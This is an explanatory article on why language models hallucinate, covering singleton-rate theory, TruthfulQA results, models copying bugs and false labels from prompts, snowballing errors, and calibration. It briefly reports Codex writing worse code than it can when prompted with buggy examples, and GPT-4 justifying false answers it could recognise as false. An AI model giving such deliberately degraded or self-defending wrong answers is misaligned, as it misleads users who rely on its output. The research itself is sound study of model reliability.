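In the rule of thumb, "20% of birthday facts" means 20% of statements, not 20% of people. In the collection of ten statements, two of the four people appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. The singletons may not be the facts that the model gets wrong. The method that comes close to the minimum error rate memorises every date in the text, including those that appear once, and is wrong only about people who are missing from it. The number of singletons indicates how many such people to expect.

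### Experiments on rare facts

Two studies of earlier models had already linked errors to the rarity of facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that models answered a question more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Those models are long out of date, but obscure questions remained hard for OpenAI's 2025 models, which scored low on SimpleQA.

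Unlike those two studies, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) varied the singleton rate itself. Miao and Kearns first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false facts in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

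At the highest singleton rate, the error rate is only half the singleton rate. This is compatible with the theorem only if miscalibration accounts for the difference, and miscalibration did rise along with the singleton rate. But Miao and Kearns say they used the theorem as a guide and did not strictly check the inequality. Their results are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

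They then fine-tuned four small, older models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer false statements, and the models learned faster. In one experiment with the smallest T5 model, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times each towards the end of training. This increased miscalibration but reduced false statements in freely written biographies by about 40%.

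This apparently simple remedy worked very differently in GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chat models. Late repetition made GPT-2 hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8–10%. Repeating examples both early and late helped neither model family. Repetition also had a drawback in the T5 model. When Miao and Kearns asked it for particular facts, its accuracy stayed near the level before the repetition, while a model trained without repetition kept improving.

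Part of the gain probably comes from how it was measured. The 40% figure is for biographies the model writes without being asked about a particular person, so the model can lower its error rate by writing mostly about people it can describe accurately. A user who asks about anyone else gets little benefit from this. Miao and Kearns also warn that repetition could bias a model towards the repeated facts.

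### Facts that are in the text but don't fit in memory

The theorem concerns errors about facts missing from the text. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that a model with limited memory can make confident errors even if the text contains every true fact. Their model sees one claim at a time and gives its confidence that the claim was one of the training facts. It can treat every other claim as false, so with enough memory it would never be wrong.

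With too little memory, we might expect the model to forget some facts or to be unsure about all of them. Guo and Li prove that neither is the best use of the memory if training minimises cross-entropy loss and facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims. The best strategy gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims zero confidence, but a fraction q of them get exactly the same confidence as the facts. The fraction depends only on the memory available for each fact:

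bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

A model trained on correct text can still give wrong answers about rare facts because storing the exact set of facts takes more memory than storing a larger set that includes them all. With 10 bits of memory per fact, the model gives one false claim in 1,024 the same confidence as a fact, and each further bit halves that share. Suppose that 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers are real book numbers. With 20 bits for each real number, the model still gives about 9.5 million false numbers the same confidence as the real ones. A confidence cut-off can't remove the false numbers without removing the real ones too.

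Guo and Li trained a tiny network on 15,145 random strings of letters. As the theory predicts, it also gave high confidence to some false strings. When they gave the true strings more weight in training, the network recognised them better but also accepted more false ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 random numbers or real book numbers. The information it stored was 14–22% above the theoretical minimum for its error rates, so even a pretrained model came close to the predicted trade-off.

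These models were trained on claims labeled "true" or "false", but pretraining text doesn't have such labels. It is also unclear how much memory a large model has for rare facts. Guo and Li argue that it may be far less than you would expect from its number of weights, because learning language and reasoning lowers the loss more and so takes priority. If so, a model may not reliably store a rare fact that appears only once in its training text. A model that can look up facts in an outside source doesn't have this limit.

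### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models, so results like these don't imply that every language model must hallucinate. As a counterexample, they describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, yet it is consistent with the theorem because it abstains far more often than such replies appear in the training text, which makes δ large.

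In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues add that models after post-training "should be poorly calibrated", meaning that they should not match the frequencies in the text. A model that lacks an answer should abstain even when most web pages about the topic give one. Its stated confidence can still be well calibrated.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem holds however many there are. People write "I don't know" when they lack the answer, which has little to do with which facts the model has learned. Post-training can teach the model to say it when the model lacks the answer, though common benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining.

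*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion by defining hallucination differently. It treats a language model as a computable function, counts any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, and proves that no such function can give the correct output for every problem. Under this definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever an answer exists, so the result doesn't rule out a model that avoids wrong answers by abstaining. It also doesn't show how often a model would fail on the questions people ask.

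*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) considers a system that gets more and more strings from an unknown language and never learns which strings are invalid. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) summarises the result: the system can eventually produce new strings that are all valid, even in cases where it can never identify the language. This shows that such generation is possible, which seems to contradict the claim that hallucination is inevitable.

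A system that produces only valid strings may still leave out most of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study this trade-off between consistency (producing nothing invalid) and breadth (covering everything valid). For many collections of possible languages, a system that goes beyond its examples can't have both. The researchers compare their work with Kalai and Vempala's, which quantifies the error rate but requires calibration and further assumptions about the training distribution. A program that answers from a database and otherwise abstains is consistent but lacks breadth.

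Das and Srivastava find that the decisive property for avoiding errors in Kalai and Vempala's setting is innovation, their term for the probability that a model produces statements that are not in its training text. If the training text is all true, every false statement is new. They also prove that a model that produces new statements will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training text alone doesn't prevent this. Poor calibration therefore helps only if the model also makes fewer new claims, as it does when it abstains. Overconfidence about its guesses doesn't by itself reduce the number of new claims.

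### Objections to the assumptions

Das and Srivastava's result relies on Kalai and Vempala's assumption that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption suits birthdays unusually well, but it is wrong for sums, since a model that has learned to add can write "17 + 38 = 55" without having read it. Many other facts about people are somewhere in between. A first name gives some indication of when a person was born, and a profession gives some indication of what they studied. A model that learns such patterns can do better than a random guess, so the theorem for arbitrary facts may overstate the errors for these questions.

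Kalai and colleagues' theorem applies to the probabilities of a model's final answers, however the model arrives at them, including by step-by-step reasoning. Galileo's *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate?*, a company blog post, objects that the theory ignores such reasoning and gives the letter count in DEEPSEEK as an example. Kalai and colleagues use the same example to show that a better model can remove an error.

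A more serious limitation is that the theorem weights each question by how often it comes up in the training data. Kalai and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic for user prompts and say that error rates may be higher when it fails. That is true if users ask about more obscure people than the text covers. If they mostly ask about famous people, the error rate can be well below the singleton rate.

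Some of the theorem's other simplifications lead it to understate errors. It assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, as when the prompt specifies a date format. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a model has to recognise the same fact in different wordings. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no false statements, so its bound leaves out the errors that a model copies from false statements in real training text.

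## How models copy common misconceptions and mistakes in the prompt

Many people write online that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds. They are wrong, but a model that predicts their writing accurately will give the same answer. A false answer that a model gives because people often write it is called an imitative falsehood. It comes from text that the model has learned well, unlike an invented birthday, which comes from a gap in the training text.

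Models also copy errors from the text just before the answer. If a prompt contains buggy code or false examples, the most likely continuation often contains similar errors. The same is true when the model itself has just written a false statement.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 short questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they learned to write 380 more, which they didn't test on the model.

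An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was true. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. Their human baseline is a single person with internet access, who answered 250 of the questions in under two minutes each. The table gives percentages of all answers:

| Who answered | True | True and informative | False and informative |
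|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 14.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 19.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 19.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4 | 18.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1 | 21.4 | 41.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5 | 10.9 | 86.8 |
| Human | 94 | 87 | 6 |

Larger models gave fewer true answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror. This example suggests that small models scored better partly because their answers contained so little information. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with model size.

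Evasion is only part of the explanation. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where a model can't avoid the question, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

Better prediction can make a model repeat a misconception. Suppose that 60% of the people who write about broken mirrors mention bad luck. A weak model that has not learned this pattern spreads its probability over many vague continuations. As the model improves, its loss falls and the probability of "bad luck" moves towards 60%. Greedy decoding, which Lin and colleagues used, always picks the most likely next token, so the model then gives this false answer every time.

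The helpful prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who was told to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It raised the share of true answers from 20% to 58%, but nearly all of the gain came from answers that gave no information, and the share that were both true and informative rose by only three points. The prompt did almost halve the number of informative falsehoods. The harmful prompt contained three sample answers by a conspiracy theorist. Given this prompt, GPT-3 answered a question about the sweetener aspartame with a list of diseases that included cancer, lupus and autism. Both prompts shifted the weights in the source mixture towards a different kind of writer.

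### The selection of questions

GPT-3 scored low partly because Lin and colleagues had removed questions that it answered correctly. It might also have answered the remaining questions wrong because of odd wording rather than misconceptions.

To test this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. GPT-3 wrongly said fortune cookies came from China, but it gave the right country for chocolate chip cookies. On these altered questions, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. Larger models were also less truthful on the original questions in GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that had not been used to select the questions. Its largest model was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size.

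On the 380 untested questions, the four GPT-3 models had average truth scores of 0.38, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.28, from smallest to largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. On all 817 questions, they scored 0.33, 0.31, 0.24 and 0.21. The largest model was less truthful than the smallest on both sets, but the drop from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters appears only when the selected questions are included. Selection may therefore explain that drop, but not the overall decline.

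### Later models

Other groups soon tested four newer models. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, on human preferences, and WebGPT could search the web. DeepMind had trained Gopher on more heavily filtered text. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as though every conversation began with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. All four did better than GPT-3, but even WebGPT, the best of them, scored far below humans.

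In the multiple-choice test, the larger versions of InstructGPT, Gopher and Anthropic's model improved with size again. Anthropic's model without post-training declined as GPT-3 did, so in this case post-training reversed the trend, not size. The improvement with size was also slow. Lin and colleagues roughly extrapolate that an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for the human.

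Newer training methods haven't always helped. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two evaluations, on TruthfulQA and several other tests, in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these results don't show that the reasoning itself causes the errors, because comparisons between post-training recipes change the whole training process at once (*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, 2026).

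A high score on TruthfulQA is now weak evidence of truthfulness. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. A model can score well by declining to answer or by often answering "no". Most of the gain that Joshi and colleagues got from fine-tuning on true answers did not carry over to other misconceptions. Lin and colleagues warn that a good result doesn't show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field or in long answers.

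### When a familiar association overrides the question

A common association can mislead a model even when it is true. Text about special relativity often mentions Einstein. Suppose a user describes a physicist who did not formulate that theory and asks whether he is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The right answer is Fermi, but "special relativity" makes "Einstein" a likely continuation. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate: Testing Reasoning Against Priors* to introduce what they call inference misalignment, in which a frequent association favours a different answer from the one the prompt supports.

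Their theory compares two paths to an answer, the right one and a shortcut. Under its assumptions, the odds on the wrong answer are at least roughly the ratio of how often the two associations occur in the training text:

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ frequency of shortcut / frequency of right association

If the shortcut is 20 times as frequent, the wrong answer is therefore at least about 20 times as likely. But the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two paths, and that assumption covers a large part of what the theorem is meant to explain. If the prompt favoured the right path by 50 to 1, the right answer would be 2.5 times as likely as the wrong one. A more general version allows the prompt to shift the balance by a limited factor.

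The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Hu and colleagues took pairs of similar scientists, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model saw the description and the two names and had to choose. In separate questions, the researchers asked about the facts needed to decide. They tested 2,925 such items without web search:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Wrong choices | Items with both separate questions right | Wrong choices on those items |
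|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Reasoning mode | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% |

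At low reasoning effort, Claude chose wrongly on 19% of the items for which it had answered both separate questions correctly. These mistakes made up 61% of its errors, so missing facts can't be the main cause. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rate should be read with some caution because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions.

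It is less clear that frequency causes these errors. All eight configurations did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas they should have done worse if they simply chose the more familiar name. GPT-5.2 with high effort, for example, chose wrongly on 8.2% of those items and on 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, post or field, rather than general fame, but they could not measure how often such links occur in the models' training text.

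A second set of 500 questions required no knowledge of scientists, because the prompt contained the information needed to answer correctly. The questions were based on one in which someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which suits the short distance but leaves the car at home. On questions of this type, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4%.

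### Buggy code in the prompt

In all these cases, the misleading pattern comes from the training text, but it can also come from the prompt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed this with Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. They wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 programming problems. One solution should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing if the first planet is farther from the Sun than the second. Such code runs without an error message, and a reader can easily miss the mistake.

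In one version of the prompt, Codex saw three problems with correct solutions before a new problem to solve. In another, the three solutions were all subtly wrong, and a third version had no examples. Across 158 problems, Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

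The gap plausibly grows with model size because a small model that can't tell a subtle bug from correct code can't imitate the bug. A larger model can tell them apart, so it predicts, often correctly, that a file with bugs will contain more. The gap is the difference in results between two kinds of prompt, so its growth doesn't mean that larger models wrote worse code overall.

Chen and colleagues call this misalignment, which they define as giving a result the user doesn't want when the model can produce the wanted one and can tell which of the two the user wants. Codex's results with correct examples show that it could write better code. The researchers did not test the second condition, but assumed that fine-tuning could easily teach Codex to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy prompts were so unusual that they confused the model, but thought this unlikely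 because GitHub has plenty of poor code.

Bugs can also come from the training text when the prompt has none. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-3.5 completed code with the same faulty call that the code's programmers had once written and later fixed. Public code often includes both the old and corrected versions of a program, and a model may memorise the wrong one. Post-training that rewards code for passing tests should make models less likely to copy bugs from either the prompt or the training text, because the reward depends on whether the code works, not on whether it resembles the code around it.

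### What happens inside the model

To find out where this copying happens, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave eleven models up to 40 sample classifications with correct or false labels, then asked them to classify a new item. The false labels were consistent, so in one toy task every vegetable in a prompt might be labelled "sport".

False labels in the prompt lowered accuracy, and more of them lowered it further. With 40 examples, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 28 points less accurate than with correct labels. It gave the particular wrong label that the examples pointed to about twice as often as it had with no examples, so its errors were not just random.

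A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each revising the result of the one before. Halawi and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the intermediate layers to see what it would have answered if processing had stopped there. In the early layers of GPT-J, accuracy was similar whether the examples in the prompt were correct or false. For nearly all of the 14 datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones.

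The researchers then switched off parts of GPT-J after layer 16. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its other main parts, called MLPs, process each position separately.

| GPT-J | Accuracy, false examples | Accuracy, correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without the late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Without the late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
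| Without the late MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Attention heads in the late layers therefore cause most of the copied mistakes. Some of them attend to the labels of similar items. When the new item is "beet", such a head attends to the label "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic" and raises the probability of "sport". Halawi and colleagues identified the five strongest such heads using only the toy task. On the other datasets, removing them closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with false examples and prompts with correct ones, while removing random heads made little difference.

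These numbers are for the model with the clearest effect. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, removing the late layers raised accuracy with false examples by less than one point, which is within the margin of error. Following the examples also may not be a mistake, since a user who labels every vegetable "sport" may want the model to do the same. But random labels, which offer no consistent rule, also lowered GPT-J's accuracy, by 15 points. The effect persisted in all three instruction-tuned models the researchers tested, which were small by current standards.

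### Defending an early mistake

A model's own output becomes part of the text it continues. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested what follows when the first word of an answer is wrong. They wrote 1,500 yes/no questions, 500 each on whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given US state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began its answers with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98%.

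A model does too little computation per token to test a large number for primality or trace a long route. The first word of its answer is therefore partly a guess, and the explanation has to fit it. Asked whether 10,733 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factors 3 and 3,577, whose product is 10,731. In a new session, it correctly answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims as wrong when given them separately, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes such cases to association, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the text strengthens the link to the wrong output.

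The test design affects both sets of numbers. The correct answer was "yes" to every prime-number question and "no" to all the others, so a model that tended to give the opposite answer could score far below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 got 17% right. The second step tested only false claims, so a model that generally tended to say "no" would seem good at recognising its errors.

When the prompt asked the models to think step by step, they got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. Reasoning before answering gave the models more tokens in which to compute the answer, but the reasoning steps could also introduce mistakes. When GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, about 95% of its answers contained a false claim that it could recognize as false when shown the claim separately. Raising the temperature didn't help.

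Zhang and colleagues proposed training models on examples that go back and correct an error, and many reasoning models now make such corrections to some extent. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) followed errors through long chains of reasoning. The models adopted 26% of the errors that came from outside material and corrected or rejected the rest. In the same group of cases, they adopted 56% of the errors that came from their own knowledge. Sometimes a model identified an error in the outside material but adopted it anyway.

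The kind of post-training may affect how often a model repeats the same flaw in its reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) examined wrong answers for this repetition and found it more often in a model with only supervised fine-tuning than in one that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two models were different to begin with, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

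### Long answers and model size

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that snowballing gets worse as models grow. He estimated how the share of unsupported claims changes from the start to the end of a long factual answer. The table gives his results for the Qwen3 family on one of three benchmarks, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported at the end |
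|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The relative increase in error rate is about eleven times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest, which is the basis of Chakrabarti's title. But the biggest model is more accurate at every stage, and its error rate rises by 17 percentage points, less than the 4-billion-parameter model's does. Its relative increase looks large because its error rate starts low. On this benchmark, larger models make fewer errors overall, but their errors still accumulate.

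He also found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Difficult topics could also cause this pattern, so he checked answers that contained both kinds of claim and found the same result. This doesn't fully rule out difficulty as the cause, because one answer can have an easy part and a hard part.

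An intervention by Chakrabarti gives better evidence of cause. As a model wrote, he compared its token probabilities with a stronger model's. Where the two diverged sharply, he made the tokens with unusually large disagreements less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same. In six models from three families, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. But the adjustment uses the stronger model at every step, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge rather than from preventing one error from leading to another.

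## Why wrong answers sound certain even when the model has signs of doubt

A base model that spreads its probability evenly over all possible birthdays gives each date about 0.3%. Whichever date the program samples, it produces a sentence like "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July", which sounds as certain as a sentence about Einstein's birthday. The doubt is visible only in the probabilities or in the disagreement between repeated samples.

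When asked for a date, a model could express doubt by writing "I'm not sure, but perhaps 3 July". Pretraining teaches it to hedge about as often as people do in similar text, but people hedge because of gaps in their own knowledge, not the model's. People do hedge more about obscure subjects, which the model also tends to know less about, but the two sets of gaps overlap only partly.

### How often people write "I don't know"

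People mostly write about what they believe they know. If 1,000 people read a question on a forum and 20 think they can answer it, the thread gets up to 20 replies and the other 980 write nothing. A model trained on such threads learns that answers follow questions, although hardly any readers had an answer.

Direct evidence from training text is thin. One useful count comes from Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, who searched posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, in a widely used pretraining collection called the Pile:

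| Uses per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certain phrases, such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| Uncertain phrases, such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

Uncertain phrases are about four times as common in these answers as certain ones, which contradicts the simple claim that web answers sound certain. But even the uncertain phrases appear only about once every 2,300 words. Most answers probably contain neither kind and just state something, though a longer list of phrases would have matched more hedges. The count also covers only one group of websites and can't include people who read a question but didn't answer.

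People don't always use phrases of certainty and doubt literally. Zhou and colleagues read a sample of posts and found that people often used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and "I think" to correct someone politely. A model that learns these habits learns to use such phrases to show politeness as well as degrees of belief.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested whether small base models hedge more on questions outside their training data. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and counted phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps". None of the models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions, although they assigned lower probabilities to unfamiliar text. The researchers attribute the amount of hedging to the style of the training text. Classical Chinese texts often include the courtesy "This foolish minister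 does not know", while hedging is rare in Wikipedia. However, GPT-2 answered only 30 questions and the Japanese models ten each, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results are also weak evidence about larger models, because the test covered only small ones.

### Expressions of certainty in the prompt

If a model treats "I'm certain" as a habit of certain writers, putting the phrase in a prompt may not improve the answer. Zhou and colleagues inserted 50 such expressions between a trivia question and its answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and let the model continue. Across four sets of questions, the largest GPT-3 model was right 47% of the time after expressions of uncertainty and 40% after expressions of certainty. They found a similar gap in most of the other OpenAI models they tested:

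| Model | Accuracy after emphatic phrases ("I'm certain") | Accuracy after hedges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% |

Phrases that express certainty are more common in questions than in answers on Stack Exchange, so they may make the model draw more on text written by people who are stuck. Zhou and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the loss of accuracy, but did not test it by changing the training text. Verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows caused much of the loss. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named the right capital city only 14% of the time, while many other phrases led to perfect scores. Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between how unusual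 a phrase was and how accurate the answers were, though people rarely introduce a capital city with "We realize it's".

The percentages of certainty stated in prompts didn't match the models' accuracy either. When its answer followed "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 got 57% of the questions in one trivia set right. Raising the figure to 100% lowered the probability of the right answer in 21 of 28 comparisons. In a sample of 100 posts containing "100%", only three claimed complete certainty, while 44 used the figure with a negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure". The models tested are several generations old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

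### How readers take a flat statement

Readers treat a statement without any hedge as fairly confident. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes sentences that five people rated for confidence from 0 to 100. The averages for six of them are:

| Wording | Average rating |
|---|---|
| "I'm positive that..." | 90 |
| A flat statement about where two people first met | 78 |
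| "The general consensus is that..." | 70 |
| "I would say..." | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been..." | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm..." | 35 |

The ratings cover only one sentence for each wording, so the topic of that sentence may have affected them. Still, a reader who takes an unhedged statement as 78% certain will be badly misled by a date that had a probability of 0.3%.

Wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 68% of the time for "I would answer it's" and 4% of the time for "I don't know, maybe it's". Hedges therefore work as warnings, but a model has to use them when its answer is likely to be wrong. Post-training can discourage them, because the people who compare responses tend to dislike hedging.

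### Asking a model about its own answers

A model's probabilities can help predict its errors, depending on how researchers extract those probabilities. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki et al., 2020) found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated when answering questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) found much better calibration in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters.

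The format explained part of the difference. If the prompt lists the possible answers as (A), (B) and (C), each answer has one letter, so the model doesn't have to divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and other wordings. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because the models chose that option too rarely. Comparing several answers is evidently easier for a model than judging that all of them are wrong.

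For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer, showed it the question and answer again, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability the model gave to (A) P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding solved examples improved it, and for short answers, also showing the model five of its own sampled answers improved it further. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general.

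P(IK), the probability that "I know", is the model's estimate, made from the question alone, of how likely it is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, counted how many were right, and trained the model to predict that share through an extra output. They then tested whether the predictions carried over to other tasks. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher P(IK) than one it usually gets wrong. Guessing would give 0.5.

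| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all tasks except school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still ranked questions from other tasks better than chance, but its percentages were often badly off and mostly too low. P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for anyone, which wouldn't be self-knowledge. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, though perhaps not much.

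### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures confidence in open-ended answers without asking the model to judge them. The researchers sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1 and group those with the same meaning, usually using another language model. The semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if the largest group is right for 70% of the questions with that confidence. If the model guesses a birthday from 365 equally likely dates, the largest group would usually contain only two or three of the 50 answers, so the confidence would be low, as it should be for a guess.

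The pretraining objective does not refer to meanings, so it is not obvious why such calibration should appear. The proposed reason resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that δ should be small because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. Here the adjustment would move probability between meanings. If a model gives its top answer 70% probability but that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting a little probability from all wordings of that answer to the other answers.

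*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers the loss. The paper then assumes that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. To make such an adjustment, the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question, before it starts answering. The paper gives only partial proofs for this step, so its argument relies largely on experiments.

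More than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models support the theory. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, and their calibration did not improve with size. A small model is right less often, but its answers also disagree more with one another. The researchers also trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

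Post-training has often made models overconfident. One comparison covered three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Cross-entropy loss, used in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data, whereas DPO's loss does not. GPT-4 also became less well calibrated after post-training.

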